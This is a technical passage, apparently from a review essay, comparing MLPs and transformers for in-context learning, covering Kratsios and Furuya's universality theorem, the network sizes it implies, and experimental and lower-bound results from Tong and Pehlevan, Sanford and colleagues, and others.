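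The proof rests on what a very simple attention head can detect. The head reduces each token to a single number $y_j$ and averages these numbers with weights proportional to $e^{cy_j}$:

$$L(c)=\frac{\sum_j y_j\,e^{cy_j}}{\sum_j e^{cy_j}}.$$

With $c=0$, the contexts (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) both have an average of 0.5, because all tokens get equal weight. With $c=1$, the average for (0, 1) rises to about 0.73, because the larger token gets more weight, while the other stays at 0.5. Furuya and colleagues prove that any two different contexts give different averages for some choice of the head's parameters. For single-number tokens, the derivatives of $L$ at $c=0$ determine the averages of $y$, $y^2$, $y^3$ and so on, which together fix the whole distribution. For tokens with more dimensions, the same argument applies to their projections onto each direction.

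The rest of the transformer's universality proof uses the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. If a collection of continuous functions on a suitable space includes the constants and, for any two different inputs, a function that takes different values on them, then sums of products of those functions can approximate every continuous function on the space. Attention heads supply the functions, and the MLPs between the attention layers approximately multiply them, so the transformer's proof also depends on MLPs.

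Language models hide later tokens from earlier ones, so order matters to them. To handle this, Furuya and colleagues attach a time between 0 and 1 to every token and treat the pair as the token. They prove a similar theorem under stricter conditions on both the contexts and the function. The theorem does not cover rotary position embeddings, which change every attention layer.

### Universality through the prompt

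In other theorems, "universal" means that a model with fixed weights can approximate any function of the query if given the right prompt. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind. *Vocabulary In-Context Learning in Transformers*, by Ma, Xu and Cai, shows that when a single attention layer applies an ordinary activation function instead of normalising the attention weights, each context token behaves like one hidden neuron of an MLP. A prompt of 50 tokens therefore acts as a hidden layer of 50 neurons, with weights supplied by the tokens.

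Ma and colleagues then restrict the tokens to a finite vocabulary, as in a real language model. This leaves only finitely many different neurons, and repeating them can't produce every function, so a single layer is no longer universal. Adding suitable position codes restores universality, because the same word in two positions then acts as two different neurons. In June 2025, Li and colleagues constructed transformers that use a few examples to predict the outputs of general classes of functions, not only linear ones.

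Kratsios and Furuya set out to compare transformers with MLPs, which none of these results does. They ask whether one MLP can approximate a given function of context and query, as in Furuya and colleagues' theorem.

### The theorem for MLPs

Kratsios and Furuya only consider contexts with $N$ distinct tokens and $C$ tokens in total, counting repetitions. Each distinct token's weight is the number of times it appears divided by $C$. In their example, "The cat likes the dog" has a start marker and an end marker, so $N=6$ and $C=7$. The word "the" has weight $2/7$ and every other token has weight $1/7$. "The dog likes the cat" is the same context because order doesn't matter. If the tokens also carried their positions, the two occurrences of "the" would be different tokens and $N$ would be 7.

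With these limits, a context fits into a fixed-size table with one row per distinct token. Each row holds the token's $d$ numbers and its weight. The MLP takes the table and the query as input, in a single vector of $N(d+1)+d$ numbers. Kratsios and Furuya defend the limits by pointing out that every real language model has a finite context window.

The theorem also covers more functions when $C$ is fixed. Every token has at least $1/C$ of the mass, so a new largest token can't appear without noticeably changing the measure. The maximum is therefore continuous for fixed $C$, although it is discontinuous over contexts of all lengths. Lookups in which the query clearly matches one token are also continuous for fixed $C$.

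The guarantee in their Theorem 4 holds for most contexts, not all. Let $\omega(\delta)$ be the most that the target function $f$ can change when the context and query together move by a distance $\delta$. The proof covers the set of contexts and queries with $K$ cells of radius about $\delta$ and leaves thin gaps between them, whose width depends on a second radius $\delta_*<\delta$. For an output that is a single number, the MLP $\hat f$ satisfies

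$$\mathbb P\big(|f(\mu,x)-\hat f(\mu,x)|\le\omega(\delta)\big)\ \ge\ 1-cK\,(\delta^q-\delta_*^q),$$

where $c$ is a constant and $q$ is the dimension of the set of contexts and queries. The probability refers to a reference distribution spread fairly evenly over this set, not to the distribution of real text. Choosing $\delta_*$ close to $\delta$ narrows the gaps and brings the probability close to one. In the gaps themselves, which form the exceptional region, the MLP can be wrong by more than $\omega(\delta)$.

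### How the MLP works

The MLP in the proof is a very large lookup table. Kratsios and Furuya choose $K$ landmarks, each a context with a query, so that every input lies within $\delta$ of at least one. They number the landmarks and give earlier ones precedence, because balls around the landmarks overlap and the network needs a rule for which landmark to use. Cell $k$ contains the inputs within $\delta_*$ of landmark $k$ that are farther than $\delta$ from every earlier landmark.

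To decide whether an input belongs to a cell, the network must compute the Wasserstein distance between the input context and the landmark. ReLU layers can do this exactly. Suppose the context has two tokens $x_1,x_2$ and the landmark has $y_1,y_2$, all single numbers with equal weight. There are only two ways to pair them up, and the distance is the cheaper one:

$$W_1=\tfrac12\min\big(|x_1-y_1|+|x_2-y_2|,\ |x_1-y_2|+|x_2-y_1|\big).$$

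ReLU layers can compute absolute values through $|t|=\mathrm{ReLU}(t)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$ and minimums through $\min(a,b)=a-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$. With the landmark (0, 1) and the context (0.1, 1), the two pairings give sums of 0.1 and 1.9, and the distance is half the smaller sum, 0.05. If the context is (1, 0.1) instead, the sums swap places and the minimum is the same. The network is therefore exactly invariant to token order, even though it has no weight sharing. However, it must compute a sum for every pairing, and six tokens already have $6!=720$ pairings.

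Repeated tokens make this harder, because a token with weight 2/7 may have to split its mass between two destinations. The optimal plan is always one of finitely many candidates, but the candidates depend on the weights. Kratsios and Furuya therefore build a separate subnetwork for every combination of weights in the input and the landmark, and a switch that turns on the right one. The switch works because the weights are multiples of $1/C$, so different combinations are never arbitrarily close.

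The rest is simple. A ramp turns the distance into a signal that is 1 up to $\delta_*$ and falls in a straight line to 0 at $\delta$. Multiplying this signal by "not in an earlier cell" for each earlier landmark gives $\Phi_k(\mu,x)$, which is 1 inside cell $k$ and 0 in all the others. The output is

$$\hat f(\mu,x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(\mu^k,x^k)\,\Phi_k(\mu,x),$$

so every input in a cell gets the correct answer for that cell's landmark. Since the input is within $\delta$ of the landmark, the error is at most $\omega(\delta)$. The exceptional region exists because a continuous network can't jump from one stored answer to the next, and the ramps need room.

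In the earlier multiplication task, the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) with the query 4 should give 12. If these form a landmark, the MLP has 12 stored in its weights. The pairs (1, 3.1) and (2, 6) with the same query are only 0.05 away and may fall in the same cell. If they do, the MLP returns the stored 12 again without working out a multiplier, while the least-squares answer is 12.08.

The multiplications explain why the abstract speaks of MLPs with "trainable activation functions". Kratsios and Furuya let training adjust the shape of the activation function:

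$$\sigma(t)=\begin{cases}\alpha_1t^{\,p} & \text{if } t\ge 0,\\ \alpha_2t & \text{if } t<0.\end{cases}$$

Setting $\alpha_1=1$, $p=1$ and $\alpha_2=0$ gives ReLU. With $p=2$ instead, the network can square numbers, and squares give exact products through $ab=\tfrac14\big((a+b)^2-(a-b)^2\big)$. Exact products are mostly a convenience, because a plain ReLU network can multiply two numbers between 0 and 1 to within $\varepsilon$, using a number of weights that grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Kratsios, Neuman and Petersen (2026) recall this standard result in *Adaptivity Under Realizability Constraints*.

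### How large the MLP would have to be

For the part of the network that recognises one cell, Kratsios and Furuya's Lemma 9 gives a width of order $Nd+N!\,N^{2C-2}$. With the limits of their example sentence, $N=6$ and $C=7$, the second term is

$$6!\times 6^{12}\approx 1.6\ \text{trillion}$$

neurons, leaving aside constant factors. The depth is of order $d+N^{N+2C-3}$, and here the second term comes to about 17 trillion layers. All this is for one cell and a context of seven tokens. (The theorem itself states a shorter formula, but it applies only when tokens have at least $N^N$ dimensions, or 46,656 in this example.)

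The number of cells can also be very large, since it grows roughly as $(1/\delta)^q$. If six tokens and a query can all vary freely in two dimensions, $q$ is 14, and halving $\delta$ multiplies the number of cells by about 16,000. This is the same curse of dimensionality as in Yarotsky's bound for ordinary functions. It's milder if the contexts that matter fill only a low-dimensional part of the space, because $q$ is the dimension of that part.

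These figures are upper bounds for one construction, so they do not prove that an MLP needs anything like this size. Even for this construction, they are very loose. The factor $N^{2C-2}$ allows for 2.2 billion combinations of weights, but in the example exactly one of the six tokens appears twice. The input and the landmark therefore each have six possible patterns, which makes 36 combinations. For each combination, a direct count gives 1,320 candidate plans for moving the mass. A network that checked all of them would compare 47,520 plans, about 33 million times fewer than the 1.6 trillion in the bound.

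For many functions an MLP doesn't need to compare contexts with landmarks at all. Write the least-squares formula for $n$ pairs as

$$G=x_q\cdot\frac{\frac1n\sum_i x_iy_i}{\frac1n\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

For each pair, an MLP can use one small subnetwork to approximate $x_iy_i$ and another to approximate $x_i^2$. It then averages each set of outputs over the pairs, divides the first average by the second and multiplies the result by the query. Six pairs need twelve of these subnetworks, and the number of neurons grows in proportion to the number of pairs.

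The same design works for every function in Furuya and colleagues' theorem. By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a function of the query and of averages of suitable token functions can approximate any in-context function that is continuous over contexts of all lengths. The number of averages depends on the target function and the accuracy but not on the number of tokens. An MLP for $n$ tokens can therefore use $n$ copies of the subnetworks that compute the token functions, plus one network that combines the results, so its size grows in proportion to $n$ rather than $n!$. This argument doesn't cover lookups and maximums over long contexts, and the size of MLP they need remains a separate question.

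### A shorter route to the same result

For a fixed context size, the classical theorem already implies that a suitable MLP exists. We can write the context as a table, as Kratsios and Furuya do, and treat the target as a continuous function of $N(d+1)+d$ numbers. The theorem covers all continuous functions, including those like the target whose value doesn't depend on the order of the rows. An MLP with one hidden layer and ordinary ReLUs can therefore approximate the target to any accuracy on any closed and bounded set of contexts, with no exceptional region. Tong and Pehlevan had suggested this a year earlier in a footnote about universal approximation.

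Kratsios and Furuya's proof adds an explicit bound on network size and a network whose output is exactly independent of token order. It also relates the problem's difficulty to the geometry of the contexts. But their main claim, that MLPs are also universal for contexts of limited size, does not depend on the details of their construction.

That is fortunate, because some details of the proof are unresolved. Lemma 9 uses $N!\,N^{2C-2}$ as an upper bound on width, but the lemma it relies on gives the same expression as a lower bound for its network. The step that bounds the exceptional region also uses an inequality that generally runs the other way, so the argument doesn't establish the stated rate at which the region shrinks. Kratsios and Furuya posted the paper on 5 February 2025 and had not revised it by August of that year. In February 2026 McMaster University, where Kratsios works, still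 listed the paper as a preprint.

### Turning an MLP into a transformer

Kratsios and Furuya also prove, in their Proposition 11, that a transformer can reproduce any MLP exactly. Their construction disables attention by setting the query and key matrices to zero, which makes every score zero and gives every token the same weight regardless of content. The value matrices contain the MLP's weights, scaled up to cancel the averaging. The resulting transformer has the same depth and width as the MLP, $N$ heads in each layer, and at most twice as many non-zero parameters.

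In 2026, Kratsios and colleagues gave an even simpler version of this conversion for a slightly different definition of a transformer. They treat the whole input as one long token. Attention gives a single token a weight of one, so it just multiplies the token by the value matrix. One head per layer is enough. The result is a transformer only by definition, since it has no separate tokens to share weights across.

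This conversion turns the size bound for MLPs into a size bound for transformers. Kratsios and Furuya take the matching bounds as a sign that the two architectures have the same in-context approximation power. But the conversion only goes from MLPs to transformers. It proves that a transformer, broadly defined, never has to be much larger than an MLP for the same function, but it doesn't show how much smaller the transformer could be.

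The opposite conversion is possible for a fixed number of tokens, but it takes more weights. An MLP can imitate a transformer by using small ReLU subnetworks for its multiplications, exponentials and divisions, but it needs a separate copy of the transformer's weights for every token. For a block with 12 million weights and a text of 1,000 tokens, the copies alone take 12 billion weights, not counting the subnetworks that imitate attention. This too is only one way to build such an MLP, but it suggests that the real increase in size is far smaller than the trillions in Lemma 9, though large enough to matter in practice.

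### What the proof rules out

MLPs are also universal in context, so this property cannot explain why transformers do better on contexts of limited size. Kratsios and Furuya are right about this, and the shorter argument from the classical theorem makes it hard to dispute. The result also undermines the cruder explanation that MLPs are the wrong kind of network for learning in context. Tong and Pehlevan had already trained MLPs to learn in context on simple tasks.

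But Kratsios and Furuya go further. They ask whether the transformer has "an approximation-theoretic advantage over the MLP", answer no, and infer that its advantage "must stem from a statistical or optimization phenomenon". In the abstract, they say more cautiously that the cause is "likely" to be something like inductive bias or training stability. Either way, the inference does not account for the possibility that two universal architectures have different approximation errors at sizes that someone could build.

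At any fixed size, neither architecture is universal. Kratsios and colleagues use a standard argument to show that for every limit on the number of weights, there is a continuous function with values between 0 and 1 that no ReLU network within the limit can approximate with a worst-case error below 1/2. A network that always outputs 1/2 does just as well. This is because a network with a limited number of weights can't produce every pattern of high and low values on a large enough set of points, whereas continuous functions can. The same argument applies to a transformer of fixed architecture. So at a given size, each architecture has functions it can't approximate, and these may differ between the two. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues cite tasks on which MLPs have to be much larger than transformers.

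In the 2026 paper, Kratsios and colleagues also compare two learners that are equally powerful without a size limit but unequal with one. Both try to reconstruct an unknown function from a few of its values. One has to choose all its sample points in advance, and the other can choose each point after seeing the earlier values. In one family of problems, the samples reveal a list of numbers $s$ and the location of a hidden spike, whose height is some complicated function of $s$. With unlimited computing power, both learners reconstruct everything exactly, because the first can calculate the height from $s$. If both must be ReLU networks of limited size, the calculation is too hard for the first learner, but the second can get the height by sampling the function at the spike. This example compares ways of gathering data, not architectures, but for architectures too, equal power without a size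 limit does not imply equal power with one.

The inference also has a gap involving context size. If we require one network to work at every length, as Furuya and colleagues' theorem does, the transformer has an approximation advantage that more data or better training cannot remove. Kratsios and Furuya reply that real context windows are finite, which is a fair but limited answer. With padding, an MLP built for the longest allowed context also covers shorter ones, but it must be large enough for the longest from the start.

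## The view that MLPs match transformers when data are plentiful

Kratsios and Furuya proved that suitable weights exist, but training might never produce them. In 2024, Tong and Pehlevan had already trained ordinary MLPs on the standard small tests of in-context learning and found that, with enough training, they did about as well as transformers. On this view, an MLP's design builds in weaker assumptions about its input than a transformer's does, which is a handicap when data are scarce but matters less as data become plentiful and varied.

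### Equal compute and unlimited data

Tong and Pehlevan compared plain MLPs, a simplified MLP-Mixer and transformers, using the same total training compute for each. They generated every batch of 128 examples afresh, so the networks could not improve by memorising individual examples. They averaged their main comparisons over five runs.

An MLP needs less arithmetic per example than a transformer, so it could train on more data with the same compute. In the regression task, the longest MLP runs lasted about 2 million batches (262 million examples), and the longest transformer runs lasted 600,000 (77 million examples). In classification, the longest MLP runs had eight times as many batches as the longest transformer runs.

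The regression task was as described earlier, but now with eight hidden coefficients, some noise and eight example pairs in each context. The best possible predictor here is ridge regression, a form of least squares that favours small coefficients. At high compute, all three architectures came close to its error. At low compute, the transformers did somewhat better, though the results overlapped a good deal.

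For classification, each context contained eight labelled points, four from each of two clusters, and a query point from one of these clusters. There were 2,048 clusters and 32 labels in all. A network could memorise the label of every cluster, or it could find the query's neighbours in the context and copy their label. All three architectures reached almost zero loss. At low compute the plain MLPs did slightly better than the transformers, although many of the MLPs stopped improving for a while when they were only guessing between the two labels in the context.

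To see when networks memorise, Tong and Pehlevan drew the regression coefficients from a fixed pool. With a small pool, every architecture memorised the pool and chose the coefficients that fitted the context, like the network that stores ten multipliers in the earlier example. With a larger pool, they all switched to a method close to ridge regression, which also works for new coefficients. Transformers switched at a somewhat smaller pool size than the MLPs. In classification, plain MLPs also needed more clusters than transformers before they began to rely on the context. So transformers needed less variety in the training data, even in experiments where final error differed little.

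More variety did not always help. When every context had entirely new clusters and at least 16 points, all the architectures, including transformers, did no better than guessing between the two labels. They learned the task when the set of clusters was large but fixed.

### Longer contexts

The plain MLPs failed at regression once the context had more than 26 pairs. Their error approached that of a network that always outputs zero. Mixers stayed close to the optimum at every context length. Transformers mostly did too, but their results were less stable for long contexts.

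An input of 26 pairs and a query is only 243 numbers, so this limit is very low. Approximation power can't explain it, because an MLP could give every pair after the eighth a weight of zero and do as well as it does with eight pairs, which is far better than always answering zero. Good weights exist at the same width, but training did not find them. Every example was new, so a shortage of data is not an obvious explanation. The remaining explanation is that optimisation could not find good weights in the available training time.

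Abedsoltan, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Scaling versus Task-Scaling in In-Context Learning*, found a related weakness. They trained MLPs and transformers on either 100,000 or a million regression tasks. Both improved with more training tasks, but only the transformers improved with more examples in each context.

Abedsoltan and colleagues then gave the MLP some extra inputs, which they computed with a stripped-down form of attention that has no trainable weights. One of these inputs was

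$$\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q),$$

which compares the query with each example and adds up the labels in proportion to the match. For single numbers, this is the least-squares formula from earlier without its denominator. With these inputs, the MLP also improved as contexts grew.

A plain MLP has to learn the product of example and query separately for each position in the context, which gets harder as the context grows. Attention computes these products directly, but weight sharing may be enough for this task, since Tong and Pehlevan's Mixer handled long contexts without attention.

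In classification, the plain MLPs did well at every length that Tong and Pehlevan tested. One likely reason is that a few matching points are enough to determine the answer, whereas good regression combines information from all the pairs. The limit of 26 pairs does not apply to all regression tasks, however. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) gave MLPs 39 points on a curve built from sines and cosines and had them predict a 40th. They generalised to new combinations of curves much as transformers did, and failed in much the same places. Each point was only a pair of numbers, so the whole input was about a third the size of the one at which Tong and Pehlevan's MLPs broke down. The size of the input may matter more than the number of examples.

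### Relational tasks

Tong and Pehlevan also used three tasks from psychology in which the answer depends on how the inputs relate to one another:

- In match-to-sample, the network sees five points spaced evenly around a circle and has to pick the one closest to a query point.
- In the sphere oddball task, it sees a cluster of six points, one of which has moved away from its original place, and has to pick that one.
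- In the line oddball task, five points lie on a line through the origin and one lies off it.

MLPs beat transformers at equal compute on all three tasks, by a wide margin on the first two and a small one on the third. They also did better on inputs unlike those in training. When the circle's size changed, the MLPs still found the nearest point, while the transformers' accuracy fell quickly. When the oddball in the sphere task was farther away than in training, the MLPs still found it every time, while the transformers often missed it. But no network did well when the points on the circle, which had always come in clockwise order, came in random order, so the MLPs had evidently not learned a fully general notion of "nearest".

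These results are weak evidence against attention. Each input had only 12 numbers, and the transformers had a single attention head and at most 32 dimensions per token. Unlike the MLPs, the transformers also had a normalisation step just before the output, which keeps their output scores within fixed limits. Tong and Pehlevan observed that the MLP's score for the oddball kept rising as the point moved away, while the transformer's levelled off. Normalisation would cause this in any network, so it may account for part of the MLPs' advantage on unfamiliar inputs.

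### Symbols that never appear in training

The success of MLPs on relational tasks seemed to contradict a theorem in Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023). *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* studied tasks in which only the pattern of symbols matters. The simplest is to label a pair of symbols 1 if they are the same and 0 if they differ. A network trains on pairs such as AA and AB, then is tested on pairs of new symbols, such as CC and CD.

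Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that an MLP trained by gradient descent fails this test on average, however long it trains and however much data it has. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The MLP receives each symbol as a "one-hot" vector, which has a 1 in that symbol's place and 0 everywhere else, and these vectors stand end to end.
- The initial weights are independent random numbers from a normal distribution.
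- The patterns consist only of interchangeable symbols, with no fixed words, and at least two patterns have different labels.
- There are at least as many unseen symbols as positions in the input.

The MLP fails because the weights connecting the inputs for C and D to the first layer never receive a useful update. These inputs are always zero in training, so the weights remain random. The MLP also uses unrelated weights for C in first position and C in second position. CC and CD therefore each produce a pair of unrelated random signals, so the MLP's average output must be the same for both. If that average is 0.5, the squared error is at least 1/4 on each, and any other average makes one of the errors larger.

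Boix-Adserà and colleagues note that MLPs are universal approximators, so weights that solve the task do exist. The theorem is about what training finds. They also proved that a sufficiently wide one-layer transformer, of which they train only the last layer, does generalise to unseen symbols if it has enough varied examples. (Transformers have a similar weakness of their own. The same paper argues that large ones fail to copy an unseen symbol to the output.)

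Tong and Pehlevan objected to the one-hot inputs. In practice, networks first turn each symbol into a vector, called an embedding, using the same table at every position. In Boix-Adserà and colleagues' analysis, only the transformer had such a table. If the MLP has one too, the proof no longer works. C becomes the same random vector $c$ in both positions, so CC is $(c,c)$ and CD is $(c,d)$. An MLP can tell them apart by subtracting one half from the other.

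They tested this on the same-different task with an MLP that had four hidden layers of 256 neurons. It trained on half of the symbols for 10,000 batches, and the test used the other half. Test accuracy was well above chance with about 512 symbols in total, and nearly perfect with more than about 4,096.

The theorem and the experiment do not conflict, because they concern different inputs. Boix-Adserà and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude in their abstract that "classical fully-connected networks" fail to learn to reason. But Tong and Pehlevan understate the theorem's significance when they call the one-hot scheme "pathological". The embedding table is a form of weight sharing. If each position had its own random table, C would again be represented by two unrelated vectors and the original argument would apply. The MLP succeeds once it has a little of the weight sharing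 that transformers have throughout.

Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, worked out how an MLP can solve the same-different task. Four hidden neurons are enough. If $s(z)$ is the sum of the entries of a vector $z$, they can compute

$$f(z_1,z_2)=|s(z_1+z_2)|-\rho\,|s(z_1-z_2)|,$$

and the network answers "same" when $f$ is positive. For identical vectors the second term is zero, so the answer is right. For two different random vectors, $f$ is negative with probability $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\rho$, which is about 94% for $\rho=10$ and 99.4% for $\rho=100$.

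Whether training finds such a solution depends on its settings. If the hidden neurons change a lot during training, the MLP learns the task from few symbols, whatever the length of the vectors, but if they barely change, the number of symbols it needs can grow with the square of that length. The amount of data an MLP needs therefore depends partly on how it is trained.

### Later comparisons

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) gives the most direct recent support for the view that data matter more than architecture. Li and Webb gave networks three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by the first two tokens of a new triple, and the networks had to complete the new triple by the same rule. After "cat dog cat, sun sea", for example, the answer is "sun". A plain MLP given the five embeddings concatenated into one vector learned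 the task perfectly, as did a transformer the size of GPT-2 Small.

Li and Webb also tested whether the networks represented the rule separately from the tokens. They measured the average difference in internal activity between ABA and ABB inputs, added it to the activity for a new input, and checked whether the network then gave the other rule's answer. It did every time, in both architectures. The effect was much weaker in both when each token had appeared in training only as A or only as B. The test is less precise for the MLP because it has no separate activity for each token. They had to change its whole hidden layer, whereas in the transformer they changed only the activity at the third token. They say that how the MLP implements the rule remains an open question.

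The transformer learned the task in about 20,000 steps and the MLP in about 40,000. At 24 inputs per step, that is roughly 480,000 examples against 960,000. But the MLP was much smaller, and a rough count from the layer sizes suggests that it used only about a tenth as much arithmetic in total. The transformer wins if we count examples, and the MLP wins if we count compute, as Tong and Pehlevan did. (A smaller transformer might have been enough for this task, so the difference in compute may not say much about the architectures.)

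Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, report a case in which an MLP did well with limited data. They trained a one-layer transformer to multiply two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number, such as 165. It saw 30% of the multiplication table, which for 165 is about 8,200 products, and had to work out the rest. A version without attention, which read the embeddings of the two numbers side by side, generalised faster and performed equally well. Chen and colleagues mention this only briefly and give no figures. With two numbers in fixed places there is also little for attention to do. Still, the result shows that a transformer does not always have the advantage when data are scarce. (Paren's parity experiments of the same year also had mixed results.)

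### Whether weaker assumptions win as data grow

Tong and Pehlevan explain their results with what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson" of AI research: as compute and data increase, general methods overtake methods with more built-in knowledge. A correct assumption about the task reduces the data a network needs, because the network doesn't have to learn it from examples. This advantage shrinks as data increase, because a network without the assumption can learn the same thing from enough examples. But a wrong assumption may continue to do harm however much data there is.

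Their clearest example is an MLP that receives only the dot products between points, which measure how well the points line up. It needed the least compute of all on match-to-sample and the sphere oddball task, where the answer follows almost directly from these products. It failed completely on the line oddball task, where the plain MLP did well.

Tong and Pehlevan give a second example from ordinary regression, where the coefficients never change and the input is a single list of 64 numbers. A transformer that treated each number as a token needed far more compute than an MLP. When they grouped the numbers into larger tokens, the difference shrank, and it nearly vanished when the whole list was one token. Dividing an input into tokens evidently makes a transformer less efficient when the input has no natural divisions.

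Transformers can outperform MLPs when the data have structure. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, MLP-Mixer did worse than a transformer at predicting cellular automata, in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours, probably because Mixer had to learn each position's neighbours separately.

The example with dot products is less relevant to transformers than it looks. That network had no hidden layers, so it could only take weighted sums of the products, and these were probably not enough to find the point off the line. With two hidden layers added, it solved the task. Its problem was most likely approximation error, which no amount of data can remove. A transformer's assumptions are much milder, because a large enough transformer can approximate any continuous in-context function. With unlimited data and size, the argument is therefore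 a reason to expect MLPs to match transformers in accuracy but not to overtake them, though MLPs could still take less compute to train.

It is also unclear how much data would count as plentiful. *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, MLPs can achieve the best possible rate of improvement on in-context classification. But two methods can improve at the same rate while one needs a hundred times as many examples. According to Tong and Pehlevan, a network generalises if it fits the training data, neither the network nor the target changes too abruptly, and every new input lies close to one from training. In the worst case, the number of examples this requires grows exponentially with the size of the input. Their regression MLPs trained on up to 262 million examples to learn a rule with eight coefficients. On photographs,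 plain MLPs remained far behind after training on 12 million examples.

Tong and Pehlevan used only synthetic tasks, mostly with short contexts. They acknowledge that an endless supply of new data favours the MLP, and say that transformers could well dominate where data are limited. They also think it is unclear how the two would compare at scale on real tasks.

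## Approximation power at limited size

MLPs did well in those tests partly because the inputs were short. For example, the MLP that Chen and colleagues trained to multiply took 256 numbers as input and had twice as many hidden neurons, 512. For a text of 1,000 tokens with 1,000 dimensions each, a layer only as wide as the input would have a million neurons and, if fully connected, a trillion weights. Both architectures can approximate the same functions, but an MLP may need far more neurons to do it, so approximation power at limited size could still explain why transformers outperform MLPs.

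Universality requires only that some finite size is enough, while efficient approximation depends on how fast the required size grows, for instance as the context gets longer. When the context becomes ten times as long, one universal architecture may need ten times as many neurons and another only a few more. Kratsios and Furuya's figures for the size of an MLP are only upper bounds. To show that MLPs must be large, we need to prove a lower bound, a size below which no MLP can work.

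### Looking up named tokens

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, proved such a bound for a task they call sparse averaging. The input has $T$ tokens. Token $i$ carries a vector $z_i$ of $d$ numbers and a list $y_i$ of $q$ positions, and the output for that token is the average of the vectors at those positions:

$$\frac1q\sum_{j\in y_i} z_j .$$

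*Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the task to sparse token selection, in which the whole input has only one list $y$ of positions and the output is the average of the tokens at those positions. If the tokens are 5, 2, 9 and 4 and the list names positions 1 and 3, the answer is 7. If it names positions 2 and 4, the answer is 3. The same rule applies to tokens that change with every input, much as the relevant tokens change when a model answers questions about a passage.

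Sanford and colleagues proved that one attention head can do sparse averaging to any accuracy with a width of order $d+q\log T$, where width is the length of the vectors the head works with. An MLP needs at least $Td/2$ neurons in its first layer to get within $1/(2q)$ of the right answer on every input, if $q$ is at most $T/2$. Doubling the context length doubles the MLP's minimum number of first-layer neurons but adds only a fixed amount to the head's width.

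The bound for MLPs is less surprising than it looks, because sparse averaging requires $T$ averages at once. For the inputs that Sanford and colleagues use in their proof, nearly every output is the token's own vector divided by $q$. The network therefore has to reproduce about $Td$ independent numbers, which can't all pass through a much narrower layer. Sparse token selection is a better test because its output has only $d$ numbers.

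### How attention finds the named positions

The simplest way to label $T$ positions is to give each its own dimension, but then the width grows in proportion to $T$. Sanford and colleagues use random vectors instead, with entries $\pm1/\sqrt{m}$ in $m$ dimensions. Each vector's dot product with itself is 1, and its dot product with any other is probably close to 0. The number of nearly perpendicular vectors that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so $T$ positions need only about $\log T$ dimensions.

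Each token's key is the code of its position. If the list names one position, the query is that position's code. For several positions, the query is roughly the sum of their codes, with a correction that makes its dot product with each of them exactly 1. Its dot product with every other code is at most 1/2. The head multiplies these scores by a large number $\alpha$ before turning them into weights, so each named token gets a weight of at least

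$$\frac{e^{\alpha}}{q\,e^{\alpha}+T\,e^{\alpha/2}} .$$

With 1,000 tokens, three named positions and $\alpha=20$, the 997 other tokens together get at most 1.5% of the weight. With $\alpha=30$ they get about 0.01%, and the head's output is almost exactly the average of the three.

The logarithm hides a constant that matters for short inputs. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues used codes with 170 dimensions for 200 positions, which is hardly fewer than one dimension per position. (Sanford and colleagues managed with 7 dimensions for 20 positions.)

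The width also excludes the MLP in Sanford and colleagues' construction, which processes each token separately and looks up the right query for each list. Wang and colleagues point out that this MLP may have to be far wider than the attention head. They avoid the problem by supplying the query as part of the input, which *Transformer Learns Optimal Variable Selection in Group-Sparse Classification* (2025) calls "somewhat impractical". Wang and colleagues suspect that a transformer with a few more layers could compute the query without being wider, but they don't prove it.

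### Why a narrow first layer loses information

Sanford and colleagues' bound concerns the worst case, so an MLP might still do well on typical inputs. Wang and colleagues ruled this out for sparse token selection when the tokens consist of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution and every list is equally likely. If the first layer has fewer than $Td$ neurons, then

$$\text{expected squared error}\ \ge\ \frac{T-q}{Tq(T-1)},$$

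whatever the number of later layers and whatever the activation function.

The proof starts from the first layer, which multiplies the $Td$ token numbers by a matrix $W$ and adds a term that depends only on the list. If $W$ has fewer than $Td$ rows, there is a unit vector $v$ with $Wv=0$. Moving the tokens along $v$ doesn't change the input to the first neurons, so it can't change the output.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the input's component along $v$. Because the tokens are normally distributed, $\varepsilon$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of everything the network receives. If the list contains only position $i$, the right answer includes the term $\varepsilon v_i$, where $v_i$ is the part of $v$ that lies in token $i$. The network's best guess for $\varepsilon$ is its mean, 0, so its expected squared error is at least $|v_i|^2$. These squared lengths sum to 1 over all positions,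 and each position is equally likely, so the average error is at least $1/T$. This is Wang and colleagues' bound for $q=1$, and longer lists need only a little more algebra.

Suppose there are two tokens with one number each, and the first layer has one neuron, which computes $x_1+x_2$. If the sum is 1, the tokens could be 0.5 and 0.5, or 2 and −1. When the list specifies the first token, the best guess is half the sum, and the average squared error is 1/2, which equals the bound.

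The MLP receives the list together with the tokens, but in the first layer the list can only add to the sums, not change how much each token contributes to them. The MLP must therefore carry forward all the token information that any possible list could require. In attention, the list determines the weights on the tokens. This difference remains however the list is written, so giving the MLP the same finished query as the transformer would not help.

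### How much the bound matters

An MLP that is one neuron too narrow hardly suffers. With $q=1$, the bound guarantees an error of only $1/T$, whereas a network that always outputs zero has an error of $d$. For 1,000 tokens with 1,000 dimensions, that is a millionth of the error. But every further missing neuron hides another direction and adds at least as much again. With $m$ neurons in the first layer, a share of at least

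$$1-\frac{m}{Td}$$

of the error remains. A first layer with 4,000 neurons for a million input numbers leaves at least 99.6% of it. So the bound is serious for an MLP that is much narrower than its input.

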